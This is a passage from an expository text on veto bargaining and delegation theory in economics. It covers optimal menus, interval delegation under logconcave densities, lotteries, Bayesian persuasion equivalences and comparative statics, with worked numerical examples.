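Condition (i) is the full-delegation condition applied only above c, so it rules out further gaps there. The other two compare the types just above c/2, who accept c, with the types just below, who veto. They play the same part as the condition for no compromise, with c/2 in place of 1/2. If too many types lie just below c/2, he should add a lower option to win them over. (For other concave utilities, the conditions are sufficient if we replace u′(t) in (ii) with u′(c) + κ(c − t) and u′(s) in (iii) with u′(0) − κs.)

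When loss is linear, condition (i) requires the density to be decreasing above c; conditions (ii) and (iii) require the average density between c/2 and c to equal the density at c/2, and the tangent to the graph of F at c/2 to lie on or below the graph from 0 to c.

For example, suppose the density rises linearly from 0 at v = 0 to a peak at v = 0.36, then falls linearly to 0 at v = 1. The best threshold is 0.6. A quarter of the types lie below 0.3 and veto, and half lie between 0.3 and 0.6 and take 0.6. The average density between 0.3 and 0.6 is therefore 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, which is also the density at 0.3. The density is lower below 0.3, so a lower option would win over too few types to justify offering it. The density falls above 0.6, so the proposer has no reason to remove any options there. His expected loss is 0.517, compared with 0.547 under full delegation and 0.609 under no compromise.

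### Why intervals are often best

These conditions hold for a large class of familiar distributions, those with logconcave densities. A density f is logconcave if its logarithm is a concave function, which means that f′/f, the proportional rate at which the density grows, never rises as v increases. The uniform, normal and exponential densities are logconcave. So is f(v) = 2v, because f′/f = 1/v, which falls as v increases.

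The third corollary is that if the density is logconcave on [0, 1] and the proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two, then some interval menu is best, possibly one of the two extremes. The best interval is unique if the density is strictly logconcave, meaning that f′/f is strictly decreasing, or if his loss has any quadratic part. Otherwise several intervals can tie, as in the uniform example with linear loss, where every threshold from 0 to 1 gives him an expected loss of 1/2.

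To see why logconcavity matters, recall that a narrow gap around v is worth cutting if u′(v)f′(v) is greater than 2κf(v), or equivalently if

u′(v) × f′(v)/f(v) > 2κ.

While the density is rising, both factors on the left are positive and neither increases with v, so their product does not increase. Once the density starts to fall, the left side is negative. So if narrow gaps benefit the proposer anywhere, they do so only at the lower end of [0, 1], up to some dividing point. An interval menu has its gap in this lower region.

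The proof also needs to show that W has a single peak, so that a threshold that satisfies the balance equation is the best one. In the online appendices, Kartik and colleagues write the slope of W at c as

W′(c) = ∫ (v − c)G′(v)dv, taken from c/2 to c,

where G is the expression κF − u′f. Since v − c is negative over this range, raising the threshold helps as long as G is falling between c/2 and c, and hurts once G is rising there. Logconcavity ensures that G falls first and then rises, if it does both. The best threshold lies where the range from c/2 to c straddles the turning point.

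If the proposer's loss is linear, the weaker assumption that the density has a single peak is enough. That peak must then lie between c/2 and c whenever the best threshold is inside (0, 1). In the example above, the peak at 0.36 lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

Interval menus appear in related problems too. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) considers a regulator who can restrict the prices that a monopolist may charge but cannot pay him. Only the monopolist knows his costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap and allow any price below it. The cap is higher, giving the monopolist more choice, if he is free to shut down.

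### An example with a rising density

Suppose now that the density is f(v) = 2v, so F(v) = v². High types are more likely than low ones, and the average type is 2/3. With quadratic loss, the expression for full delegation is 2v² − 4v(1 − v) = 6v² − 4v. This falls until v = 1/3 and rises afterwards, so the proposer does better than under full delegation by leaving a narrow gap in the menu below 1/3.

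Since the density is logconcave, the best menu is an interval. The balance equation has these parts:

- u′(c) = 2(1 − c)
- F(c) − F(c/2) = c² − c²/4 = 3c²/4
- f(c/2) = c
- u(c) − u(0) = 1 − (1 − c)² = c(2 − c)

The left side is therefore 3c²(1 − c) and the right side is c²(2 − c). Dividing by c² gives 3(1 − c) = 2 − c, so c = 1/2.

All three conditions hold, which confirms this. Condition (i) holds because 6v² − 4v is increasing above 1/3. Conditions (ii) and (iii) both concern the product of u′(x) = 2(1 − x) and the average density between 1/4 and x, which is x + 1/4. This product, 2(1 − x)(x + 1/4), equals 3/4 at x = 1/4 and at x = 1/2, is larger between these points, and is smaller below 1/4, as both conditions require.

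The proposer's expected loss has three parts:

- Types below 1/4 veto. They have probability 1/16 and cost him 1 each, so they contribute 12/192.
- Types from 1/4 to 1/2 take 1/2. They have probability 3/16 and cost him 1/4 each, so they contribute 9/192.
- Types above 1/2 take their ideal points and contribute ∫(1 − v)²2v dv from 1/2 to 1, which is 10/192.

With the best threshold, the proposer's expected loss is 31/192, or about 0.161. Under full delegation it is 1/6, or 32/192. Under no compromise he loses 1 whenever v is below 1/2, which has probability 1/4, so his expected loss is 48/192. The best threshold thus lowers his expected loss by only 1/192 compared with full delegation. By coincidence, it raises the veto player's expected loss by the same amount, from 0 to 1/192. Knowing v would help the proposer far more, lowering his expected loss to 8/192.

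The proposer's expected loss from the menu [c, 1] is 1/6 − c³/6 + c⁴/4. A threshold of 2/3 is as good for him as no threshold, and anything higher is worse. If he is unsure where to set it, setting it too low is therefore a much smaller mistake than setting it too high.

With linear loss, the same density leads to a very different menu. Because the density is increasing, the proposer does best with no compromise, offering only 1. His expected loss from [c, 1] is 1/3 − c³/12, which falls as c rises. The table compares three menus for the two distributions.

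| Proposer's expected loss | Full delegation, [0, 1] | Interval, [1/2, 1] | No compromise, {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform density, quadratic loss | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| Uniform density, linear loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Density 2v, quadratic loss | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.250 |
| Density 2v, linear loss | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.250 |

For density 2v and a mixture with weight γ on quadratic loss, the balance equation gives c = (1 + γ)/(4γ) whenever this is below 1. The no-compromise menu therefore remains best for γ up to 1/3, and the threshold c then falls to 1/2 as γ rises to 1.

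### When an interval is not best

The argument for intervals fails if the density falls and then rises, meaning that the proposer thinks the veto player is probably either quite reluctant or quite keen. Suppose the proposer's loss is linear and the density is lowest at some point d. Below d the density is falling, so he should offer everything between 0 and the highest option he offers below d. Above d it is rising, so he should remove everything between the lowest option he offers above d and 1. Kartik and colleagues show that he can drop that lowest option too. The best menu then consists of the interval [0, x] and the option 1.

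For example, suppose the density falls in a straight line from 1.5 at v = 0 to 0.5 at v = 0.64, then rises in a straight line to 1.5 at v = 1. The best menu is [0, 0.4] together with 1. Types below 0.4 take their ideal points, types from 0.4 to 0.7 take 0.4, and types above 0.7 take 1, the proposer's ideal outcome. If the menu had no gap between 0.4 and 1, every type would take its ideal point. The gap therefore gives the proposer a worse outcome from the middle group, which contains 20% of the types, and a better one from the 32.5% above 0.7.

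We can find x by a similar balancing to before. Raising x slightly gives the proposer a better outcome with the types between x and the midpoint (1 + x)/2, but types at the midpoint switch from 1 to x. The two effects balance when the average density between x and the midpoint equals the density at the midpoint, which happens here at x = 0.4. His expected loss is then 0.508, compared with 0.523 under full delegation, the best interval menu, and 0.555 under no compromise.

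The proposer in this example accepts almost any small change but insists on the whole of a large one. He leaves 0.6 off the menu, even though he prefers it to 0.4, because some types who now take 1 would choose 0.6 if it were offered.

When the distribution has several peaks and dips, the best menu can be even more complicated. Kartik and colleagues note that for some distributions a proposer with linear loss has to offer something strictly between 0 and 1 but nothing close to either end. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give conditions under which a menu of two separate intervals is best. Their results cover a wider range of problems, including ones where the proposer's preferences depend on what the other player knows, but they require both players' utilities to have the same curvature and do not allow for lotteries.

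### More than one fallback

In these results, the veto player has only one outcome to fall back on. Suppose instead that she can choose either 0 or some other outcome b after a veto, like the manager who already knows two suitable candidates. Kartik and colleagues show that the proposer can then solve two separate problems and combine the resulting menus.

The method works because b is always available. A type on one side of b never picks an option on the other side, since b is closer to her ideal point. The proposer can therefore choose the options on each side of b independently.

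If b lies between 0 and 1, the proposer chooses two menus. For types below b, he chooses a menu within [0, b], with 0 as the status quo and treating b as his ideal point. For types above b, he chooses a menu within [b, 1], with b as the status quo and 1 as his ideal point. If b lies above 1, the first menu is the one he would have offered anyway, within [0, 1]. The second lies within [1, b], where b is the status quo and he wants to pull the outcome down towards 1.

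With the density that peaks at 0.36 and linear loss, the best menu was [0.6, 1] when the only fallback was 0. Adding a second fallback at 0.8 changes nothing, because 0.8 is already on that menu. Adding one at 0.5 instead changes the best menu to [0.5, 1] and raises the proposer's expected loss from 0.517 to 0.522. The density is falling above 0.5, so he should offer everything from 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5, the condition for no compromise holds when we treat 0.5 as his ideal, so he should add nothing there.

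More generally, if the proposer's loss is linear and the density has a single peak below 1, a second fallback at or above his original threshold leaves his menu unchanged. If this fallback is above 1, the density falls between 1 and the fallback. Since he now wants lower outcomes, falling density has the effect that rising density had before, and he should offer types in that range only 1.

The same procedure works for any finite number of fallbacks, with a separate problem between each pair of neighbours. With a whole range of fallbacks, the solution can take a different form. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* gives an example from selling, where money is available. With a single fallback, the buyers who decline the seller's offer are always those below some cutoff. With a range of fallbacks and a distribution of buyers that has two peaks, the seller may do best to give a group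 of intermediate buyers the same deal, while some buyers below and above that group keep their favourite fallback.

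## Can lotteries do better, and how is a menu proved optimal?

The best menu of definite outcomes might still do worse than a procedure that involves chance. Kartik and colleagues rule this out under their conditions, but the revelation principle alone does not. It guarantees only that a direct mechanism can reproduce the result of any procedure, and that result may be random, for example because the players toss a coin to break a deadlock or one of them sometimes bluffs. To reproduce a random result, the direct mechanism has to assign a probability distribution over outcomes to each report. This is called a stochastic mechanism, and it in effect lets the veto player choose from a menu in which some options are lotteries.

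A proposer can offer a lottery without randomizing deliberately, by proposing something whose outcome is uncertain. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a president who nominates a judge for the Senate to confirm for life. Some candidates have written so much that both sides know roughly how they will rule, but confirming one with a thin record is a gamble. John Roberts had been a judge for only two years when George W. Bush nominated him to the Supreme Court in 2005, and in 2020 Vice President Mike Pence called him "a disappointment to conservatives". A nominee with a thin record counts as a lottery here only if the president can predict the nominee's rulings no better than the senators can.

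### A lottery that beats every definite menu

Under quadratic loss, a definite outcome a is worth av − a²/2 to the veto player. A lottery with average μ and variance σ² is worth

μv − μ²/2 − σ²/2.

This is the value of getting μ for certain, minus half the variance. The deduction is the same for every type, so the proposer, who cannot charge money, can use risk as a price for the outcome μ.

Kartik and colleagues use this in an example where the proposer has linear loss. The density of types rises everywhere except in a narrow band around 1/2, where it falls. Suppose it is 0.6 at v = 0, rises in a straight line to 1.05 at v = 0.45, falls to 0.95 at v = 0.55, and rises to 1.4 at v = 1. If the density rose throughout, the proposer should offer only 1. With a dip this small, that is still the best menu of definite outcomes. Types below 1/2 veto, so his expected loss is F(1/2) = 0.4225.

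Within the band, 5.125% of all types lie between 0.45 and 0.5, and 4.875% lie between 0.5 and 0.55. The proposer would gain if he could give an outcome of 1/2 to only the types in the band, because he would raise the outcome by 1/2 for the larger group and lower it by 1/2 for the smaller one. But if he puts 1/2 on the menu, every type from 1/4 to 3/4 chooses it. Then 24.1% of types move up from 0 and 25.9% move down from 1, and his loss rises to 0.431.

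Suppose he instead adds a lottery that gives 0.1 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. Its average is 1/2 and its variance is 0.2, so it is worth v/2 − 0.125 − 0.1 to the veto player. The veto player prefers it to the status quo if v is above 0.45 and to the outcome 1 if v is below 0.55, so only types in that band choose it. The proposer's expected loss falls to 0.42125.

A less risky lottery does better still. If the proposer offers 0.2 with probability 5/8 and 1 with probability 3/8, the average is again 1/2, but the variance is only 0.15. This lottery attracts types from 0.4 to 0.6. The proposer's gain doubles, and his loss is 0.42. Both gains are tiny because the dip is small.

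They also depend on the veto player being bound by the draw. If she could still veto after it, every type between 0.05 and 1/2 would take the first lottery, accept 0.1 and refuse 1. The proposer's loss would be about 0.425, larger than if he had offered only 1.

### Replacing each lottery with its average

To show that no lottery improves on a given menu, Kartik and colleagues solve an easier problem, called the relaxed problem. Its solution is worth at least as much to the proposer as any mechanism, with or without lotteries. A menu worth as much to the proposer as that solution is therefore optimal.

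For a rule α without lotteries, write S(v) for the left side of the envelope condition minus the right side:

S(v) = vα(v) − α(v)²/2 − ∫₀ᵛ α(s) ds.

Incentive compatibility requires S(v) = 0 for every type. The relaxed problem requires only that S(v) is never negative, along with the usual conditions that α does not fall as v rises and that type 0 gets the status quo. In exchange, the proposer pays a penalty. He maximises the average over all types of

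u(α(v)) − κS(v),

where κ is still the smallest value of −u″ between 0 and 1. We can think of S(v) as a fee that type v would have to pay, and that nobody would receive, to stop types from misreporting. In the relaxed problem the proposer may impose such fees, but each unit costs him κ.

Replacing each type's lottery with its average in any incentive-compatible mechanism gives a rule that is usually not incentive compatible but satisfies the constraints of the relaxed problem. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. Since va − a²/2 is concave in a, each type likes the average at least as well as her lottery. The area under α depends only on averages, so it does not change. S(v) was zero for the lotteries and is now half the variance of type v's original lottery.

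The proposer does at least as well in the relaxed problem, even after the penalty, as in the mechanism with lotteries. The function u(a) + κa²/2 is also concave, because its second derivative, u″ + κ, is never positive. By Jensen's inequality again, removing the variance raises his expected utility by at least κ/2 times the variance, which equals the penalty. A larger penalty would give a tighter bound, but this argument would then fail.

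### The multiplier for full delegation

It remains to show that the menu solves the relaxed problem. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, which here is a weight for each type. We multiply each S(v) by its weight and add the total to the proposer's objective. If no weight is negative, this never lowers the value of a rule that satisfies the constraints, and it leaves the value of an incentive-compatible rule unchanged. So a menu that maximises the enlarged objective without any constraints on S also solves the relaxed problem.

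In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the whole argument takes a few lines. Here κ = 2, and the squares cancel:

−(1 − α(v))² − 2S(v) = −1 + 2(1 − v)α(v) + 2∫₀ᵛ α(s) ds.

When we average over types, the outcome α(s) appears in the last term for every type above s, and these types make up a share 1 − s of the total. The average is therefore

−1 + 4∫₀¹ (1 − v)α(v) dv.

Now give every type a weight of 4. The average of 4S(v) is 4∫₀¹ [vα(v) − α(v)²/2 − (1 − v)α(v)] dv, and adding it leaves

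−1 + 4∫₀¹ [vα(v) − α(v)²/2] dv.

The expression in brackets is the veto player's utility. It is greatest when each type gets her ideal point, α(v) = v, where it equals v²/2. The total is then −1 + 4/6 = −1/3, so no mechanism of any kind can bring the proposer's expected loss below 1/3. Full delegation achieves this bound.

For other densities and utilities, Kartik and colleagues set the weight on type v equal to the slope of κF(v) − u′(v)f(v). In the example this expression is 4v − 2, so the weight is 4. Weights must not be negative, which is why full delegation requires the expression to be increasing. (If u′(1) is positive, as under linear loss, type 1 gets an additional weight of u′(1)f(1).)

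For an interval menu [c, 1], types below c have no weight, there may be a point mass at c, and types above c have the same weights as under full delegation. When the proposer offers only 1, all the weight is on type 1.

We can use this last case to check that 0.42 is the lowest possible loss in the example with the dip. Under linear loss the penalty disappears, and the proposer simply wants the highest average outcome. He can limit himself to rules whose outcomes average at most 1 for each type. Type 1's constraint is then

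∫₀¹ α(v) dv ≤ α(1) − α(1)²/2 ≤ 1/2.

The average outcome, ∫fα, equals ∫(f − 1)α + ∫α. Since ∫α is at most 1/2, the average outcome is at most ∫(f − 1)α + 1/2. Any rising rule between 0 and 1 is a mixture of steps that jump from 0 to 1 at some point x. For a single step, ∫(f − 1)α equals x − F(x), which is at most 0.08, reached at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. The same limit holds for mixtures, so the average outcome is at most 0.58 and the loss is at least 0.42. The menu that contains only 1 is the step at x = 1/2, where x − F(x) is 0.0775.

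In general, we can use f(1/2) as the weight instead of 1. The step at 1/2 is then best exactly when F never goes below its tangent at 1/2, which is the condition for no compromise under linear loss.

### Why the conditions are also necessary

The proposer can achieve the value of the relaxed problem if his loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two. He can take any rule that satisfies the relaxed constraints and give type v a lottery with average α(v) and variance 2S(v). The variance lowers the veto player's utility by S(v), so the envelope condition now holds exactly. It lowers the proposer's utility by κS(v), because his utility has the same curvature everywhere below 1. The variance therefore acts like a payment from the veto player that nobody receives. Under linear loss, it doesn't lower the proposer's utility.

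The lotteries must not give outcomes above 1, because the proposer's utility falls beyond that point. Kartik and colleagues therefore use lotteries over α(v), 1 and a low outcome, which may have to be far below the status quo.

It follows that if a menu does not solve the relaxed problem, some mechanism with lotteries beats it. We can see this directly for the menu that contains only 1. Take a type s below 1/2 and a type t above it, and suppose the proposer adds two lotteries:

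- the status quo, with a small chance of 2s instead;
- the outcome 1, with a small chance of 2t − 1 instead.

Type s is indifferent between 0 and 2s, so the lottery based on the status quo appeals to types above s. Type t is indifferent between 1 and 2t − 1, so the lottery based on 1 appeals to types below t. The proposer can set the two chances so that type 1/2 is indifferent between the lotteries. On average, types from s to 1/2 then get slightly higher outcomes, and types from 1/2 to t slightly lower ones.

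His gain from the lower group is proportional to u′(s) × D(s, 1/2), and his loss from the upper group is proportional to u′(t) × D(1/2, t), where D is again the average density between two points. He should therefore add the lotteries whenever the gain exceeds the loss, which happens exactly when the condition for no compromise fails.

Necessity is easier to prove for full delegation, because when its condition fails, the proposer does better by cutting a narrow gap in the menu. For other concave utilities, variance can lower the proposer's payoff by more than κ accounts for. He may then be unable to reach the value of the relaxed problem, so the conditions are sufficient for a menu to be optimal but not necessary.

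### A menu as a way of revealing information

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk obtain such results in a different way, using Bayesian persuasion. In a persuasion problem, a sender decides in advance what a receiver will learn about an unknown state, and the receiver then acts as she likes. For example, a school chooses how finely to grade its students before employers decide whom to hire. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that designing a menu with certain compulsory options is mathematically the same as deciding which states to reveal and which to lump together with their neighbours. In veto bargaining, the status quo is compulsory, and the proposer is no worse off if 1 is treated as compulsory too.

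We can treat a move from 0 to an outcome a as a series of tiny steps. The step at point s is worth v − s to the veto player, and adding these up from 0 to a gives her utility, av − a²/2. The same step is worth u′(s) to the proposer. When the veto player chooses a, she takes every step below a and none above it.

Suppose someone draws s at random between 0 and 1, and she only has to accept or refuse that one step. If she knew s, she would accept whenever s was below v. If she knows only an interval containing s, she accepts when the midpoint of the interval is below v. The message that corresponds to the menu {0.4, 1} tells her whether s is below or above 0.4. The midpoints are then 0.2 and 0.7, the same points that separated the types who choose 0, 0.4 and 1. A type at 0.3 accepts all the steps below 0.4 and refuses the rest, which has the same result as choosing 0.4 from the menu.

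Full delegation therefore corresponds to revealing s exactly, and no compromise to revealing nothing. The interval menu [c, 1] corresponds to revealing s only if it is above c. Suppose the veto player's best estimate of s is x. She accepts if v is above x, which has probability 1 − F(x), so under linear, quadratic or mixed loss the step is worth

(1 − F(x)) × u′(x)

to the proposer on average. If this function is convex, he benefits from spreading her estimates out, so he should reveal everything. A little calculus shows that the function is convex exactly when κF − u′f is increasing, so this is the full-delegation condition again.

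Lotteries correspond to noisy messages. In the example with the dip, the better lottery corresponds to a message that leaves her estimate at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. She then accepts with probability 1 − (0.32 + 0.52)/2 = 0.58. No division of the line into intervals could produce these estimates, since even telling her which half contains s would move her estimate to 0.25 or 0.75.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's own proof uses a third problem, in which a person picks one test from a menu. Each test shows only whether the state is above some cutoff, and she acts if it is. Picking a cutoff is like picking an outcome from a menu. It also makes no difference if she sees the results of all the tests, which tell her which interval between cutoffs the state is in.

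The equivalence holds only if we rewrite the payoffs when moving from one problem to the other. Suppose someone wants her decision to match a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she learns only whether the state is above 1/3, she chooses 1/6 or 2/3. But if she knows the state and has to choose from the menu {1/6, 2/3}, she switches from 1/6 to 2/3 when the state passes their midpoint, 5/12.

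This method lets the proposer's preferences depend on the veto player's type. It also allows the veto player's preferences to be asymmetric, as long as the value to her of a further increase in the outcome rises with her type and falls as the outcome gets higher. But it does not cover lotteries, and Kartik and colleagues point out that Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk do not show that their conditions are necessary. Andreas Kleiner, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack proved a slightly different equivalence in 2021, as *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) notes.

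### Curves between two bounds

*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* allows for lotteries and for fallback options that differ by type. It describes a mechanism by the utility V(v) that each type v gets from it. V is convex, and its slope at v is the average outcome for type v. V(v) is at most v²/2, the utility type v gets from her ideal point, and at least what she can get without the proposer's help. If 0 and 1 are always available, this lower bound is 0 up to v = 1/2 and v − 1/2 above that. Any convex function between the two bounds with slopes between 0 and 1 describes some mechanism, possibly with lotteries.

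A richer set of fallback options raises the lower bound, which can be a different curve for each problem. The bound can reflect a whole range of fallbacks, whereas the method of Kartik and colleagues requires a finite number.

If the proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture, his expected utility equals a constant plus

∫₀¹ w(v)V(v) dv, where w = 2κf − u′f′.

The weight w(v) is the slope of κF − u′f, so it equals the multiplier for full delegation. The proposer wants the veto player to do well where w is positive and badly where it is negative. If w is positive everywhere, the proposer should raise the curve to its upper bound, which means offering everything. If w is negative for low types and positive for high types, he would like a low curve on the left and a high one on the right, as under interval delegation. But the curve has to stay convex, so he cannot set its height separately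 for each type.

Because his utility is linear in V, at least one best curve is an extreme point, meaning a curve that is not an average of two others in the same family. Wherever an extreme curve does not follow one of the bounds, it consists of straight segments, and all types on the same segment choose the same option. The option is a definite outcome if the line through the segment touches the upper bound, and a lottery if the line stays below it. For a lottery, the distance between this line and the upper bound's tangent with the same slope is half the lottery's variance. A lottery segment can end only at the lower bound or next to a segment for a definite outcome.

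In the example with the dip, the best curve is 0 up to v = 0.4, then rises with slope 1/2 until v = 0.6 and with slope 1 after that. The middle segment represents the lottery, and both its ends lie on the lower bound.

A second theorem in the paper lets an economist guess the shape of the best curve from the sign of w and then check the guess one piece at a time. Unlike the relaxed problem, this approach requires an objective that is linear in V, so it doesn't extend to every concave utility. The theorem also gives only sufficient conditions.

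### When the proposer has no idea how likely each type is

So far the proposer has always had a type distribution F. Several papers from 2026 drop this assumption in the related problem of delegating a decision to someone better informed. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a company whose headquarters wants to invest θ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the local manager knows. The manager wants to invest θ + b. Headquarters knows b but has no idea how likely each θ is, so it judges a rule by its expected quadratic loss at the worst possible θ.

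If headquarters must choose a single fixed menu, its best option is either to offer everything from 0 to 1, with a worst-case loss of b², or to fix the investment at 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4. When b = 1/2, both give 1/4. Headquarters can reduce this to 3/16 by drawing the menu at random, allowing only an investment of 1/4 with probability 1/3 and anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The first menu does badly when θ is high and the second does badly when θ is low, so no value of θ is very bad for both.

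He and colleagues show that the best rule always includes the same default investment, excludes a range just above it, and may add an interval of higher investments whose endpoints are random. With b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, no investment between 0.41 and 0.59 is ever available, and the worst-case loss is about 0.166. No other mechanism with lotteries has a smaller worst-case loss.

This paper merges two earlier manuscripts. One of them, *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), lets the disagreement between the two sides vary with θ. If the disagreement is small at low θ and grows with θ, the manager gets his way when θ is low and faces lotteries when it is higher.

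In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) assumes that the principal knows the average of θ but nothing else about its distribution. If this average is larger than the agent's bias, the best rule is to draw an upper limit at random, announce it, and let the agent choose freely below it. If the distribution were known, a random limit could never beat the best fixed one, since its result is an average of the results of fixed limits.

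None of these models includes a veto. Jia states that there are no participation constraints, and in the work of He and colleagues the default is something headquarters picks, not a fallback the manager can insist on. The criterion would also need to change. In veto bargaining, types below 0 keep the status quo whatever the proposer offers, so his worst-case loss is 1 under every menu in [0, 1]. A more useful measure is regret, which is how much more he loses than he would have lost if he had known v. (In the company example, headquarters would lose nothing if it knew θ, so loss and regret are the same.)

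Under linear loss, full delegation has a worst-case regret of 1/2, because type 1/2 takes 1/2 but would have accepted 1. No other menu of definite outcomes does better. To bring his regret from type 1/2 below 1/2, the proposer must get her to choose some option x above 1/2. Let l be the next option below x, or the status quo if there is none. Types just below the midpoint of l and x take l but would have accepted almost l + x, so his regret from them is close to x, and x is above 1/2.

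Lotteries reduce the worst-case regret to 1/3. For every outcome y between 1/3 and 2/3, the proposer offers a lottery that gives y with probability 2 − 2/(3y) and the status quo otherwise. A type v between 1/6 and 1/2 does best by choosing y = v + 1/6, which gives an average outcome of 2v − 1/3, or 1/3 less than the most she would have accepted. Types above 1/2 take 2/3 for certain, which is 1/3 short of the proposer's ideal. The envelope condition for type 1/2 implies that the worst-case regret cannot be lower than 1/3.

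## When does the veto player get more choice?

When the best menu is an interval [c, 1], a lower threshold c gives the veto player more choice, because it keeps every option she had and adds new ones. Kartik and colleagues prove in general that the proposer's best threshold falls if he becomes more averse to risk and rises if the veto player becomes more aligned with him.

The proposer is more averse to risk if −u″/u′ is higher at every outcome between 0 and 1. The veto player is more aligned if the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with v over that range, which makes the higher of any two types relatively more likely (a likelihood-ratio shift). Both results compare only interval menus, so they hold even where some other menu would be better for the proposer.

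### Why the two results hold

If the proposer raises the threshold from c to d, so that the menu shrinks from [c, 1] to [d, 1], types below c/2 still veto and types above d still choose the same outcome. Types from c/2 to d/2 now veto but would have accepted something from [c, 1], so the proposer does worse with them. Types from d/2 to d accept d but would have chosen a lower outcome from [c, 1], so he does better with them.

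The proposer therefore does worse with the high threshold only when the veto player's type is below d/2, and does better only when it is above. A likelihood-ratio shift makes every type above d/2 more likely relative to every type below it. If the high threshold was at least as good as the low one before the shift, it is strictly better afterwards.

The argument about risk has the same form, with outcomes in place of types. Raising the threshold from c to d makes both very low outcomes, because more types veto, and outcomes near or above d more likely. A more risk-averse proposer cares more about improving low outcomes relative to high ones. So if one proposer finds c at least as good as d, a more risk-averse proposer strictly prefers c.

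Kartik and colleagues apply both results to the salesperson who decides which products to show. If the commission starts to level off for better products, the salesperson becomes more risk-averse and shows a larger range. If wealthier customers tend to want higher quality, in the likelihood-ratio sense, the salesperson shows them a smaller range than they show poorer customers.

### Why higher ideal points are not enough

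A veto player whose ideal point tends to be higher may still get more choice. Suppose the proposer has linear loss and the veto player's ideal point v has density 2v between 0 and 1. The proposer then does best to offer only 1. If half of the types at each point between 1/2 and 1 move to ideal points above 1, no type has a lower ideal point than before, yet the proposer now does best to offer every option from about 0.71 to 1.

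Types above 1 choose the proposer's ideal outcome from any menu that contains it, so he does not need a high threshold to get it from them. He set a high threshold because types between 1/2 and 1 accept 1 when they cannot have less. There are now half as many of these types, but just as many types below 1/2, who veto 1. The balance equation for the threshold becomes 1/4 + c²/2 = c², which gives c = 1/√2.

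This shift satisfies the hazard-rate order, under which the density at each point must not rise as a share of all types at or above that point. It is not a likelihood-ratio shift, because the density halves between 1/2 and 1 and stays the same below 1/2. Kartik and colleagues note that the threshold can also fall under the reverse hazard-rate order, which compares the density at each point with the types at or below it.

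### A family of densities

Linear densities show how large the two effects can be. Let f(v) = 1 + s(v − 1/2) on [0, 1], with slope s between −2 and 2. The density is uniform at s = 0 and equals 2v at s = 2. Raising s shifts the distribution upward in the likelihood-ratio order, which makes the veto player more aligned. These densities are logconcave, so some interval is optimal among all menus.

With linear loss, full delegation is best for every negative s and no compromise is best for every positive s. At s = 0, all thresholds are equally good. A tiny change in the proposer's beliefs that changes the sign of s can therefore take the veto player from a free choice to a single offer, and raise the probability of a veto from 0 to almost 1/2.

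For full delegation to be best, κF − u′f must increase in v. With quadratic loss, its slope is 4 − 4s + 6sv. When s is positive, this slope is lowest at v = 0, where it equals 4 − 4s, so full delegation stays best up to s = 1, even though high types are more common than low ones. For s above 1, the balance equation gives c = 1 − 1/s, which reaches 1/2 at s = 2.

For a mixture with weight γ on quadratic loss, and positive s, the solution is

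c = 3/4 + 1/(4γ) − 1/s.

When this value is below 0, the proposer should offer everything, and when it is above 1, he should offer only his ideal. The table gives the best threshold for several cases.

| Slope s | Linear loss (γ = 0) | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | Quadratic loss (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
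| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Greater alignment can make vetoes more common because the proposer asks for more. With quadratic loss, nobody vetoes when s is 1 or less, but one type in 16 does when s = 2. Greater alignment also hurts the reluctant types who remain. A veto player with ideal point 0.2 gets exactly 0.2 when s = 1, but she vetoes when s = 2 because the lowest offer is 0.5.

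### How uncertainty affects the threshold

Kartik and colleagues also work out thresholds for normal distributions. Raising the mean is a likelihood-ratio shift, so it raises the threshold. The threshold still rises when the mean passes 1 and the typical veto player wants more change than the proposer does, because only the part of the distribution between 0 and 1 matters.

Reducing the variance raises the threshold in their example. They set the mean at 0.45 and let the variance shrink towards zero. The threshold tends to 0.9, which is what the proposer would offer if he knew that v = 0.45. It approaches that limit slowly. With quadratic loss, the balance equation gives these values:

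| Standard deviation of v | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.48 or more | 0 |

Even a little uncertainty about the veto player's preferences makes the proposer noticeably more generous, because he gets nothing if he asks for slightly too much but loses only the difference if he asks for slightly too little.

Kartik and colleagues have a general result about distributions with a single peak, though not about variance. If the most likely type is m, and m is at least 0, the best threshold is never above 2m, the offer the proposer would make if he knew that v = m. It is strictly below 2m if m lies between 0 and 1/2. Suppose the threshold c is above 2m. All types between c/2 and c then lie beyond the peak, where the density is falling. The types he would win over by lowering c are more common than the types who would give him less, so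 he should lower it. In the earlier example with linear loss and a peak at 0.36, he would offer 0.72 to a veto player known to be at the peak, but the best threshold was 0.6.

### Why moving the status quo has no clear effect

A status quo closer to the proposer's ideal makes a veto less costly to him, so one might expect him to compromise less. Sometimes he compromises more. Take the density 2v and quadratic loss again, and let the status quo be q instead of 0. The balance equation then gives

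c = (1 − q)/2

as long as q is at most 1/3. Raising the status quo from 0 to 1/3 therefore lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. Above 1/3, the proposer should offer everything from q to 1, so the threshold rises with q.

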